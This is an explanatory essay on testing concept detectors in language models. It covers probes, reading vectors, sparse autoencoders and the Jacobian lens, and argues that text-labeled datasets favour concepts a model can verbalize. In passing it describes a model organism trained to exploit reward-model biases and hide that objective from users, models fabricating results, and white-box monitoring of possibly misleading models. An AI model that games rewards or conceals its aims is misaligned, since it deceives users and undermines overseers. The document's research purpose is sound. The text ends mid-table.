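# Why labeled concept datasets select for concepts a model can verbalize

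## How concept detectors are tested

A concept detector is a method for deciding whether a concept is present in a text, or in a language model's internal state as it processes the text. A concept here is any property that a text or state may or may not have, for example that it mentions a bridge, that its writer is angry, or that its speaker is lying. Interpretability researchers, who study the insides of neural networks, build these detectors in the hope of noticing things like deception and harmful requests while a model is running. To measure how well a detector works, they run it on texts for which they already have the correct answers. Those answers usually come from an annotator, a person or language model that has read each text and marked the concept as present or absent. The marked texts form a labeled concept dataset.

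To test whether a detector inside a model can pick up ambition where simply asking a model would miss it, researchers need texts with and without ambition. Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, built detectors for ambition, investigation, democracy and envy. To create texts for training and testing, they had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, imitate each of 30,000 short passages from old books twice, once with the concept and once without. In one pair, Jake announces that he aims to reach a million followers this year, and Sarah posts that she needs the followers to see something. GPT-4o did not always follow instructions, so they used a second prompt to have it read every example and decide the final label. They refined that prompt until the labels were right on more than 90% of at least 360 examples that people had labeled by hand. This left 11,854 examples for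 ambition.

If a prompted model can label ambition well enough to supply the correct answers, it could also serve as the detector. Abdelwahab and colleagues give two reasons against this. Prompting a large model for every concept costs too much, and a prompted model judges only the language, which may not match what the monitored model is representing, for instance when that model is trying to mislead. The second reason is more interesting, but their dataset cannot test it because a prompted model assigned every label by reading the text.

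### The detectors

The subject model is the model whose internal states a researcher studies. In the ambition study, the main subject model was Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through 32 layers. After each layer, every token has a vector of 4,096 numbers, and these vectors are the model's activations. Anyone can compute the activations of an open model, but only the developer can do so for most commercial models.

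A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations to predict a label. The simplest kind multiplies each number in the activation vector by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and converts the sum into a probability. The ambition probe for Llama-3-8B has one weight for each of the 4,096 numbers, and an output above 0.5 counts as "ambition present". High accuracy shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the subject model uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, therefore treats probe results as correlational evidence.

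A reading vector is a direction in activation space used to measure a concept. The simplest way to get one is the difference of means, which subtracts the average activation of texts that lack the concept from the average activation of texts that have it.

w = (1/n₊) Σ h₊ − (1/n₋) Σ h₋

Here h₊ stands for each of the n₊ activation vectors from texts with the concept, and h₋ for each of the n₋ vectors from texts without it. A new text with activation h gets the score h · w, the sum of the products of matching entries. Suppose activations have only two entries, and bridge texts average (3, 1) while other texts average (1, 2). Then w = (2, −1). A new text at (3, 2) scores 3×2 − 2×1 = 4, and one at (1, 2) scores 0. Some researchers, including Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) in *AXBENCH*, a benchmark of detection and steering methods, also rescale w to length one, which doesn't change the ranking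 of texts.

*Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "reading vector" and a method for finding one that can work without labels, linear artificial tomography (LAT). LAT puts each text in a template that asks the subject model to consider the amount of a concept, such as ambition, in the text. It then takes the differences between the activations of paired texts and keeps the direction along which those differences vary most.

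A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that learns, also without labels, to rebuild activations from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers then usually have a language model describe each feature from the texts on which it is active. A feature that is active on sentences about the Golden Gate Bridge becomes a detector for that bridge. A researcher who wants a detector for ambition may not find one, because nobody can specify in advance which concepts the features will match.

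A text reader is any detector, human or model, that sees only the text and not the activations. The most important one here is the prompting baseline, which asks a language model whether the text expresses a concept such as ambition. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, attach the text to a fixed instruction and parse the model's reply. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, wanted to flag conversations that could lead to significant harm, but found that models often refused to answer. They instead compared the probabilities the model assigned to two ready-made verdicts, one for high-stakes and one for low-stakes.

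A bag-of-words classifier is a much cruder way to classify text. It counts how often each word occurs, ignores word order, and learns a weight for each word from the labeled examples. For ambition, it might give positive weights to "aim" and "million". It serves as a control because it learns from the same labels as the probe but uses only word counts. If it scores about as well as the probe, word choice alone was enough to predict the labels that well, and the probe's success is little evidence that it detects the concept.

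In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate malicious prompts from harmless ones and got above 98% accuracy on prompts from the same sources. A naive Bayes classifier, a simple statistical method based on counts of words and short word sequences, mostly exceeded 95% on the same task. They then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of the malicious prompts but keep the phrasing, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes had learned the typical phrasing of malicious prompts, so they still flagged most of these harmless rewrites, and their accuracy on them fell to between 8% and 37%.

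### Scoring a detector with AUROC

A detector gives each text a score. Researchers usually use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure how well the scores separate texts with the concept (positives) from texts without it (negatives). The curve plots the share of positives the detector catches against the share of negatives it wrongly flags, as the threshold for flagging moves from strict to lax. The area under it equals the probability that a random positive scores above a random negative, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

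Five invented texts with invented scores from an ambition detector show the arithmetic.

| Text | Ambition? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "I will be running this company by thirty." | yes | 0.9 |
| "She rewrote the speech until midnight, with the nomination in mind." | yes | 0.7 |
| "Second again. He signed up for next year the same evening." | yes | 0.4 |
| "The million-dollar house stood empty." | no | 0.6 |
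| "It rained on Tuesday." | no | 0.2 |

Three positives and two negatives make six pairs. The positive text scores higher in five of them. In the sixth, the runner-up (0.4) scores lower than the empty house (0.6). The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83. A tie would count as half a pair.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so squaring all five would not change it. This makes it convenient for comparing a probe with a prompted model whose scores run on a different scale. But someone who has to act on the scores needs a threshold, and AUROC doesn't show how well a detector works at any particular one. At 0.5, this detector misses the runner-up and flags the house. McKenzie and colleagues' best probe had a mean AUROC above 0.95 on their development data, yet on the test data it caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations once they limited false alarms to 1%. The best language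 model they compared it with caught 55%.

AUROC also allows a finer comparison between probes and the bag-of-words control. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for harmful requests on XSTest, a set of prompts that uses the same alarming words in safe and harmful requests. For example, "How can I kill a Python process?" is safe, but the same question about a person is not. A classifier using counts of single words reached an AUROC of 0.679, and the best text-only classifier, which used short strings of characters, reached 0.728. Probes on four models scored between 0.878 and 0.931. On a second collection of prompts from other sources, the probes' lead over the text classifier shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20, so part of their lead on XSTest was specific to that test set.

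On XSTest, the probes plainly used more than vocabulary. But anyone who knows what a Python process is can sort those prompts from the text alone, and so can a competent language model. Both are stronger baselines than bag-of-words, which is the weakest text-only baseline a probe has to beat.

### What a comparison between probes and text readers should decide

Researchers call detectors that use activations white-box and detectors that use only text black-box. They compare the two to learn whether looking inside a model helps people oversee it. Developers need to know this before choosing which monitors to run on live traffic, and outside auditors need to know it before insisting on access to the model's internals. Results so far are mixed. *Telling FIBS* (2026) lists studies in which probes matched or beat black-box monitors, for example at detecting models that lie in response to unsafe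 requests, and one in which white-box methods gave an auditing agent no measurable help.

Some of this disagreement probably arises because a "better" probe could mean one that is more accurate, uses less compute, or has access to information the text does not show.

The simplest of these is accuracy, meaning whether the probe assigns a label correctly more often than a text reader that could in principle assign the same label. The result depends heavily on the choice of text reader. Kramár and colleagues found that their best probes for cyberattack requests did about as well as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, and better than the smaller Flash Lite. In McKenzie and colleagues' tests, probes did about as well as medium-sized language models, but prompted models with 27 and 70 billion parameters had the highest AUROC. In such comparisons, the probe has learned from labeled examples, while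 the prompted model has only an instruction. When McKenzie and colleagues added examples from the evaluation datasets to the probes' training data, the probes overtook the prompted 70-billion-parameter model. That gain may come more from the extra labels than from access to the activations.

A much stronger argument for probes is that they need little extra compute. The subject model computes its activations anyway while answering, so a probe adds only its own small calculation. Kramár and colleagues put the saving at more than 10,000-fold against language-model classifiers, and McKenzie and colleagues at about a million-fold. Some white-box methods lack this saving. The original form of LAT, for example, asks the subject model a question about each text, which takes a separate run every time. Probes also combine well with language-model classifiers. When Kramár and colleagues let a probe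 decide the clear cases and sent the uncertain 8% to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the error rate was lower than with either alone, although the error bars were wide. A probe can offer all of these savings even when any reader could spot the concept it detects.

Access is the advantage the researchers had in mind when they mentioned misleading models. A monitor with access to a model's activations can use information that is not in the text, which no text reader could recover, however capable. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) tested a pure case of this in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* They added a fixed random vector to a model's activations, with a randomly chosen plus or minus sign, and trained a monitor to tell which sign they had used. The monitor succeeded even though the text contained no clue. The benefit was much smaller on a more natural task,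 predicting whether a hint or a planted instruction had changed the model's answer. Monitors given the original activations beat the strongest monitors given only the same model's activations on an altered version of the conversation by at most 0.014 AUROC. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) similarly reports that, across several lines of work, white-box access helped less than researchers had hoped wherever the transcript already settled the answer.

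Labels assigned by reading the text are adequate for testing advantages in accuracy and cost, but testing an advantage in access requires some labels that can't be determined from the text alone.

### Detection and steering

Detection means determining whether a concept is present. Steering means trying to make the subject model express it, for instance by changing the activations h to h + αw while the model writes, where w is the reading vector and α sets the strength. Successful steering with a bridge vector makes the model mention bridges when answering a question about breakfast. The prompting equivalent is to tell the model to mention bridges.

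Success at detection does not carry over to steering, or vice versa. Zou and colleagues warned that what works for reading a concept may not work for controlling it, and in AxBench the linear probe averaged an AUROC of 0.940 at detection but 0.098 on a steering scale that runs from 0 to 2. One likely reason is that probe evidence is correlational. A direction can separate two sets of texts very well because it tracks something that merely accompanies the concept, so pushing the model along that direction may not produce the concept. A finding that prompting beats a white-box method on one task therefore may not hold on the other. Steering tests also need no labels on existing texts, though a person or a language model still has to judge whether the concept appears in the steered model's output.

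## Judgeable from text, nameable, represented and verbalizable

For every concept in a text-labeled dataset, somebody could decide from the text whether it was present. This leaves open whether the concept has a name, whether the subject model's activations represent it, and whether the model could report it if asked. Familiar concepts usually have all four properties, which makes the properties easy to mistake for one. For example, a reader of Spanish can tell that a passage is in Spanish, the word "Spanish" names the property, a language model needs that information to continue the passage, and the model answers "Spanish" when asked what language the passage is in.

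### Four definitions

A concept is judgeable from text, for a given annotator, if that annotator can label texts for it at some stated level of accuracy while seeing nothing else. In symbols, the annotator's label A(x) for a text x has to match the true answer C(x) except for a tolerated error rate ε:

P(A(x) = C(x)) ≥ 1 − ε

If the people who checked GPT-4o's ambition labels were right, ambition is judgeable for GPT-4o with ε = 0.1. That may not hold for another annotator. Few people can tell what a protein does by reading its amino acid sequence, but Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues found one protein's function in the activations of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 as it read the sequence (*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, 2026).

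A concept is nameable if a short description lets a competent reader apply it without seeing any labeled examples. "Mentions a bridge" is such a description. Nameability depends on the language and on how long the description may be, since with enough words one can describe nearly anything.

A subject model represents a concept if the concept can be decoded from the model's activations, for instance with a probe that also works on new texts, and the model uses the concept. The only way to show use is to change the part of the activations that carries the concept and check that the model's behavior changes to match.

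A concept is verbalizable if the subject model can report its presence or absence when asked. The report has to vary with the concept, because a model that answers "no envy" for every text isn't reporting on envy. If the text is enough to determine whether the concept is present, asking the subject model is the same as running a prompting baseline with that model as the reader. Otherwise, a correct report has to draw on the model's own state.

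### Cases that separate them

Annotators are often much more capable than the models researchers study, as GPT-4o was than Llama-3-8B in the ambition study. Suppose a character praises her sister's new house so lavishly that a careful reader suspects envy. GPT-4o might label the passage correctly while Llama-3-8B, given the same question, identifies only praise. The envy is judgeable from text by GPT-4o but not verbalizable by Llama-3-8B. A probe on Llama-3-8B might still detect the envy, and so do better than asking the model directly, but it could not do better than GPT-4o because it is scored against GPT-4o's labels.

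A person can also learn a concept from examples without having a name for it. Someone who reads thirty emails from a colleague called Ana and thirty from other people may learn to pick out Ana's new emails without being able to say how. "Written by Ana" doesn't count as a name in this sense, because it wouldn't help someone who has never read her emails. A probe could learn the concept from the same sixty emails. A prompting baseline would need the emails in its prompt, because an instruction alone could not convey the concept. Concepts that researchers extract from chess programs before anyone has named them pose the same problem.

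Some states of a model can't be judged from the text. Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, nothing in the text indicated which sport the model would name, but they found "Soccer" using the Jacobian lens, a method for reading activations. When they replaced the internal pattern for soccer with the one for rugby, the model answered "Rugby". The choice was represented and verbalizable, but a reader could only have guessed soccer because it is a popular answer. A reader may also be unable to tell from the text whether a speaker believes its own statement.

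Conversely, a probe can decode a property the model doesn't use. At the first layer, a token's activation encodes little more than the token's identity. A probe could learn from this whether a word starts with a letter in the second half of the alphabet, even if no later layer used that property. In that case, the property would be judgeable from text, nameable and decodable, but not represented.

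### Models that cannot report and models that will not

A model may fail to report a concept because it can't put it into words or because training has taught it to conceal it. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, describe an example of the first kind from earlier Anthropic research, in which a language model's account of how it added two numbers had little to do with how it got the result. Gurnee and colleagues examined an example of the second kind, a model organism that another team had trained to exploit known biases in the system that scores answers during training, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide this objective from users. Using the lens, they found "reward" or "bias" in its activations even on prompts such as "What is 17 times 23?", but never in a comparison model without the objective. An annotator would see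 only a correct sum in the addition example and the same kind of ordinary answer from both models in the multiplication example, and so would have no reason to label what happened inside. Labeled text datasets will therefore tend to miss such cases, though not all of them, since someone who compared many banana bread recipes might eventually notice the chocolate.

### How the Jacobian lens works

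Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic built the Jacobian lens (J-lens) to find what a model is in a position to say, whether or not it says it. The method builds on how a language model predicts the next token. The model multiplies its last activation vector by a fixed matrix, the unembedding matrix W_U, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, to get a score for every token. An older method, the logit lens, applies W_U directly to the activations of a middle layer. This works fairly well in late layers but badly in earlier ones, where the model stores the same information in different coordinates.

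The J-lens first translates a middle layer's activations into the coordinates of the final layer. If a token's activation at layer ℓ changes by a tiny amount, the final-layer vectors of that token and every later token shift slightly. For tiny changes, the shift is proportional to the change, so a matrix called the Jacobian can describe it. Each entry gives the change in one number of the final vector per unit of change in one number at layer ℓ.

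A Jacobian from a single prompt mixes the model's general tendency to say a word with whatever it happens to be doing in that prompt. To isolate the general tendency, Gurnee and colleagues averaged over 1,000 passages, each 128 tokens long, that resemble the text models learn from:

J_ℓ = E[ ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t ], with t′ ≥ t

Here h_ℓ,t is the activation at layer ℓ and token position t, h_final,t′ is the final-layer activation at the same or a later position t′, and E is the average over passages and both positions. The average includes later positions because a model may determine a word long before outputting it.

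To read an activation, one multiplies it by J_ℓ and then applies the model's usual last steps:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax( W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ) )

The norm step rescales the vector, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Sorting the tokens by probability gives a list of words, such as "Soccer" followed by other sports.

Suppose activations have two entries, and the model scores "bridge" using only the first entry of the final-layer activation. Suppose also that this entry rises on average by 0.5 for each unit of the first entry at layer ℓ and by 2 for each unit of the second. The J-lens vector for "bridge" at layer ℓ is then (0.5, 2), and an activation of (0, 1.5) at that layer scores 0 × 0.5 + 1.5 × 2 = 3 before rescaling. The logit lens omits the translation to the final layer, so it uses only the first entry and gives a score of 0.

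Each token's J-lens vector is therefore a kind of reading vector. The J-lens computes these vectors for the whole vocabulary at once, using the model and a set of unlabeled passages. It needs no annotator, but it covers only concepts that have a name in the vocabulary.

The J-space is the set of activations one can build by adding a few J-lens vectors with positive weights, usually no more than 25. Without this cap, a mixture could reproduce any activation, because the vocabulary has more tokens than an activation has entries. The J-space component of an activation is the nearest point in this set, and the remainder lies outside it.

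### What lies inside the J-space and what lies outside

Gurnee and colleagues directly tested whether a model's answers draw on its J-space by splitting concept representations in two. They took the average activation for a concept, such as a particular sport, subtracted a baseline, and separated the J-space component from the rest. The J-space component held a median of only 6–7% of the variance, a measure of its share of the vector's size. Swapping one concept for another along that component put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swaps along the rest, scaled to the same strength.

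The J-space also contains steps of reasoning that never appear in the text. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 answers 8, and "spider" appears in the middle layers before the answer. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changes the answer to 6. On 50 such questions, these swaps produced the matching new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. By the test of intervention, many of these concepts are therefore represented, although no word in the text names them. The J-space also contained "fake" and "injection" when a model read fabricated search results.

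Much of what a model needs for writing ordinary text seems to lie outside the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues sorted the features of a sparse autoencoder by how closely each matched a few J-lens vectors. Leaving aside features that push the model toward its next word, at most about 15% matched closely. The features furthest from the J-space tracked details such as the variable in a loop that counts down, the first digit of a page range in a citation, and section headings in academic papers. These are easy to describe, but the model rarely has reason to mention them.

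Grammatical tense shows the separation. Sonnet 4.5 used a passage's tense in two tasks, but "past" appeared in the lens in only one of them. When the passage called for a past-tense word, the model supplied one and "past" never appeared. When the researchers asked when the events took place, "past" appeared as the model read the same passage.

Replacing "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space, while the model read a question about a Spanish passage, shows which tasks depend on it:

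| Task | Answer before the swap | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Continue the passage | fluent Spanish | fluent Spanish |
| Say whether a passage with a French sentence inserted switches languages | Yes | Yes |

The pattern held across eight passages. "Spanish" was readable from the J-space about equally often in every task, including those where changing it made no difference. A concept can thus be readable during one task even if it affects only other tasks, so a claim that a model uses a concept has to specify the task.

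To test what the model can do without the J-space, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at every token, across a band of middle layers. They kept the directions for words the model was already likely to say next, to avoid simply blocking its answers. Sonnet 4.5 still classified sentiment, answered multiple-choice questions, judged whether sentences were grammatical and pulled answers out of passages about as well as before. On questions like the spider one, its accuracy fell from near perfect to near zero under the heaviest version of the removal. Its summaries, translations, analogies and sonnets fell below the level of an intact Haiku 4.5. Its performance on math problems dropped much less when it could write out its steps, probably because the written steps replaced the internal ones.

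The J-space component never explained more than 10% of the variance of the model's activations beyond what the same number of random directions would explain. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes this as "less than a tenth" of the model's internal activity. But variance measures the size of a signal, which is a weak guide to its share of the model's computation. The sport experiment shows that the smaller part of a signal can have nearly all the effect on what a model says.

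A concept outside the J-space can still be verbalizable. A model that breaks lines at a fixed width has to track how many characters it has written. While Sonnet 4.5 continued one such passage, no numbers appeared in the lens, and changing counts in the forties to the sixties did not move the line break. When asked for the length of a line, the same model answered 46, numbers appeared in the lens at twenty positions, and the same change made it answer 65. So the J-space at any moment holds what the current task has made reportable, and the model could report more if asked the right question.

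### What the lens can miss

The J-lens limitation most relevant to concept datasets is that it has one vector per token, so it can name only concepts that the vocabulary expresses in a single token. "Prompt injection" appears as two separate entries, and "blackmail" appears as "black". A concept that no token fits may hardly show up, even if the model represents it as a single direction. Small numbers may be an example. Gurnee and colleagues found that swapping one number word for another never changed the model's answers at normal strength. They couldn't tell whether the model computes small numbers outside the J-space or represents them in directions that don't match the tokens "three" and "four".

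They tried two extensions. The first finds a direction for each of about 12,700 common words by averaging the activations of passages that lead up to the word. It recognized longer words about as well as short ones, but it sometimes picked up the model's final answer instead of the intermediate steps. The second trains additional models to describe an activation in free phrases. On Haiku 4.5, those phrases accounted for 31% of the variance after a statistical rescaling. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 10%, but it suggests that the verbalizable share depends partly on how rich a vocabulary the researcher allows.

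The readout is an unordered list, so it can include "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing how they relate. Some lists make no sense to a human reader. The first third of the layers yields almost nothing readable, and Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether those layers hold nothing verbalizable or the lens can't read them. They also can't predict whether a model will use the J-space for a new task.

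*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) collects responses from outside researchers invited by Anthropic. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, accepts that models have a working memory for intermediate steps and that the J-lens gives useful access to it. He regards the J-space as an approximation of that memory that will miss some concepts and produce false positives. In his team's replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, the multilingual tests worked and swaps had a weak effect on the model's reports, but the poetry and arithmetic tests failed, possibly because of errors in the setup or because the model is weaker. On two-step factual questions, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate step, so that test gave little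 support for a separate intermediate concept.

Qwen's vocabulary includes many Chinese tokens, some of which express a whole phrase. Nanda found that after ambiguous sentences, such as a line of verse that could pass for prose, the J-lens returned tokens meaning roughly "what does this mean" and "this sentence". He suspects that models with mostly English vocabularies have similar states that the J-lens can't name, though he calls the result preliminary. If he is right, some states that look unverbalizable in one model only lack a token in its vocabulary.

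The remaining disagreement is mostly about consciousness. Gurnee and colleagues liken the J-space to the global workspace, which one theory of the brain describes as a shared channel that makes information available to many specialized systems at once. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop that theory, find close parallels, while Patrick Butlin and three co-authors consider the case for a workspace inconclusive. The measured shares and the swap results don't depend on who is right.

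### What a list of verbalizable concepts samples

A person or language model listing concepts to test will mostly write down everyday words such as ambition, investigation, democracy and envy, and an annotator then has to recognize each concept in a text. If the findings about Sonnet 4.5 carry over to other models, such a list samples from the small part of a model's processing that the model can readily put into words. It will contain few concepts like the running character count, which the model uses constantly but rarely needs to put into words.

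This bias affects which concepts are chosen, but it doesn't confine a probe to the J-space. A probe for envy trains on whole activations, and Gurnee and colleagues found that most of a concept's representation lay outside the J-space even when the concept had a name. The probe may therefore rely on signals that the model wouldn't use in its reports. The test doesn't show whether probes also work for concepts that have no name.

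How much this matters for safety depends on which concepts the datasets leave out. Missing page numbers and loop variables would matter little for detecting deception, and the J-space did contain words like "fake" and "manipulation" while models were fabricating results. But Gurnee and colleagues decline to claim that any sophisticated plan must pass through the J-space. Training might reinforce a harmful behavior until it is as automatic as line-breaking, and a probe's good score on ambition and envy would be little evidence that it could detect that behavior.

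## How benchmark builders choose concepts and texts

Researchers have to think of a concept before they can test a detector on it. Abdelwahab and colleagues wanted concepts connected with human activities, and say they chose ambition, investigation, democracy and envy somewhat arbitrarily. Researchers then need texts with and without the concept, an annotator to label them, and usually a rule for discarding texts whose labels look doubtful. Concepts and texts can be lost at any of these stages, and those that are hard to name, write about on request, or judge by reading are the most likely to be lost.

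Three larger studies from 2025 show this in practice. Wu and colleagues built AxBench to compare methods on hundreds of concepts. McKenzie and colleagues studied one concept, whether a conversation is high-stakes. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues gathered 113 yes-or-no classification tasks to test whether probes work better on SAE features than on ordinary activations.

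| Study | Source of the concepts | Source of the texts | Source of the labels | What the researchers removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdelwahab and colleagues | Their own choice | GPT-4o, imitating old books | GPT-4o, reading each text | Pairs without one positive and one negative |
| Wu and colleagues | Automatic descriptions of SAE features | GPT-4o-mini for positives, Gemma 2 models for ordinary negatives | The instruction to the writing model | Hard negatives too close to the concept |
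| McKenzie and colleagues | Their own choice | GPT-4o for training, six existing collections for testing | GPT-4o, reading each text | Middling stakes scores and low-confidence labels |
| Kantamneni and colleagues | Earlier datasets | Earlier datasets | Databases, human raters, the origin of the text | Some whole datasets |

### Which concepts get onto the list

McKenzie and colleagues warn that researchers who choose concepts by hand have to decide in advance what a monitor should detect, so the monitor won't cover any risk they overlook.

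AxBench seems to avoid this problem because its concepts come from features that SAEs learned from a model, and no person decided which features those would be. The SAEs belong to Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's open Gemma 2 models, and the website Neuronpedia publishes a short description of each feature. In November 2024, Wu and colleagues collected these descriptions for layers 10 and 20 of the 2-billion-parameter model and layers 20 and 31 of the 9-billion-parameter model. They sampled 500 descriptions for each of the four layers.

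Each concept in AxBench is a description of a feature, and the description can differ a great deal from the feature itself. Two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini, wrote most of the descriptions. If a feature responds to something these models can't recognize or put into a phrase, its description will be wrong or vague, and so will the AxBench concept. Some entries are specific, such as "References to rental services and associated equipment", but others, such as "Statements about the nature and condition of entities", would fit most sentences.

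The SAE scores suggest that a lot is lost at this step. Wu and colleagues used each feature as a detector for its own description, and the average AUROC was only 0.695. When they instead used labeled training examples to pick the feature that best separated the texts, the average rose to 0.917. So the SAEs usually had a feature that could separate the texts, but it often wasn't the one whose description matched. They attribute part of the poor SAE result to the descriptions, which they call "skewed towards token-level concepts", meaning that the list favors concepts tied to particular words and misses more abstract ones.

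Another of their experiments shows how much of an AxBench concept can be recovered from its description alone. Wu and colleagues introduced rank-1 representation finetuning (ReFT-r1), a method that learns a single direction for both detecting and steering a concept. They learned directions for roughly 16,000 descriptions, then trained a Gemma model to predict the direction from the description. For the 500 test concepts held out of this training, the predicted directions reached an AUROC of 0.945 at layer 20 of the smaller model and 0.965 at layer 20 of the larger one, compared with 0.965 and 0.966 for directions learned from labeled examples.

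A detector for rental services therefore needs almost no texts about rental services if someone supplies the phrase. This is expected if the concepts are nameable in the sense defined earlier. The concept "written by Ana" could not do well in such an experiment, because the phrase doesn't describe how Ana writes.

### Writing texts on request

To get positive examples, Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini an ordinary chatbot request, such as a question about why people choose private schools, and a concept to work into the answer. They told it to avoid copying words from the concept's description where possible and to make sure the answer related to the concept, even if that made it somewhat less coherent. A writer who has to fit rental services into an answer about private schools will probably mention renting something, so the method is poor at producing texts that only hint at a concept.

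The ordinary negatives, which are the same for every concept, are answers that the Gemma models gave to other requests without any special instruction. Wu and colleagues added hard negatives, which use a related word in an unrelated sense, to the test set only. GPT-4o-mini listed up to ten words connected with the concept, looked for a second meaning of each, checked that the two meanings didn't overlap, and wrote an answer using the word in its other sense. For the concept "Terms related to root in mathematical contexts", a suitable hard negative would be an answer about the roots of a tree.

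Generating hard negatives also depends on how easily a concept can be put into words. GPT-4o-mini was instructed to return no related words if a concept was too broad or referred to a particular technical term. Such concepts would have had no hard negatives, so their tests would have been easier. Each concept had 144 training examples, half of them positive, and about 72 test examples. The training examples for one concept cost less than a cent.

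When McKenzie and colleagues asked GPT-4o directly for high-stakes and low-stakes messages, it relied on words that made the stakes obvious. To avoid this, they first had it invent pairs of situations. In one situation from a pair, a teacher and her students discover that a chemical plant is dumping waste into the sea, and in the other, a different teacher's students lose interest in a composting project. GPT-4o then wrote a message that someone in each situation might send to a chatbot, varying the tone, length and language.

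They also trained a bag-of-words classifier on these messages to look for remaining giveaways. It classified 88.9% of the training data correctly, using words such as "crisis" and "emergency" for one class and "delightful" and "whiskers" for the other. They then removed the messages containing the most revealing words.

McKenzie and colleagues tested their high-stakes probe on texts from six existing collections, including doctors' notes, conversations with chatbots and social media posts about mental health. Most of these texts were not written to illustrate high stakes, so they are a harder test than AxBench's texts. A classifier based on word frequencies, which the researchers trained on GPT-4o's messages, did far worse than the probe on these collections.

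### Labels and discarded texts

AxBench labels a text as positive if GPT-4o-mini was instructed to include the concept, whether or not it did. Skipping a separate labeling step saves money, but any mistake GPT-4o-mini makes about the concept becomes an error in the labels.

Abdelwahab and colleagues had GPT-4o relabel every text and kept a pair only if it labeled one text as having the concept and the other as lacking it. The 11,854 ambition examples are therefore 5,927 pairs. If GPT-4o wrote a pair for each of the 30,000 passages, only about one ambition pair in five passed the check, and only one in seven for investigation. The pairs that passed are those in which GPT-4o could recognize from the text what it had tried to write. GPT-4o prompted with the same instructions would get almost every label right, since the labels are its own earlier answers.

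McKenzie and colleagues had GPT-4o score the stakes of every item from 1 to 10 and its confidence in each score on the same scale. They discarded items with stakes scores from 4 to 7 and items with confidence below 8, although one description of the test sets gives the confidence cutoff as 6. They labeled the remaining items low-stakes if they scored 1 to 3 and high-stakes if they scored 8 to 10. They filtered both the training and test data this way.

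In one of the discarded messages, the sender argues that disclosing an error protects "our integrity". A reader can't tell what the error was, and so can't tell how much is at stake, but the sender would know. Someone who only reads the text is at the greatest disadvantage on texts like this, so removing them can change how detectors rank. The researchers still had a good reason to remove them, because they can't score a detector on a text without a clear label.

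McKenzie and colleagues also checked GPT-4o's labels by hand, using 20 items from each collection and two people per item. The people agreed with GPT-4o's high-or-low label 87% of the time and with each other 78% of the time. Agreement was lower on Aya Redteaming, a collection of prompts that are meant to provoke harmful answers and often require knowledge of a particular culture. There the people agreed with GPT-4o on 75% of items and with each other on 58%. These items had already passed the filter, so GPT-4o's confidence did not mean that people would find an item clear. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may have learned GPT-4o's reading of "high-stakes" instead of a broader notion.

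The tasks that Kantamneni and colleagues gathered have much more varied labels. Going by the task names, 21 of them concern a fixed phrase such as "living room" or "blood pressure", which anyone can find in the text. Other tasks use human judgments of whether a sentence is grammatical or a movie review is positive. About 30 require a fact about a named person, place or work. For example, the text might be only the name "Jimmy Butler", and the probe has to determine whether he plays basketball. He does, but a reader who doesn't follow the sport couldn't tell that from the name.

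The labels for such tasks come from records, such as the sports database Stathead for athletes. These records include the right answer for obscure players as well as famous ones, so both can stay in the dataset. A language model labeling the names would probably have low confidence in the obscure ones, and a filter like McKenzie and colleagues' would then remove them. But any reader who knows enough can still answer correctly, so a large prompted model might do very well on these tasks without access to any activations.

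Labels that don't depend on a reader can also have hidden flaws. One of the 113 tasks is to tell human text from ChatGPT text, labeled by who wrote it. Kantamneni and colleagues found that a single SAE feature reached an AUROC of 0.82 on this task, although it responded mainly to punctuation. The ChatGPT texts were more likely to end in a period and the human texts in a space.

Human judgments had problems too. Kantamneni and colleagues noticed that both an ordinary probe and an SAE feature repeatedly disagreed with the labels in CoLA, a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They had three language models judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority vote contradicted the original label in 25% of cases. They concluded that the dataset is partly mislabeled. An earlier check with native speakers had found 13% disagreement. The higher figure assumes the language models' votes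 are correct, so some of the extra disagreement may come from the models' mistakes.

### Detection results in AxBench

Wu and colleagues tested the methods on all four lists of 500 concepts and averaged the results. Detection scores are AUROCs, and steering scores run from 0 to 2.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
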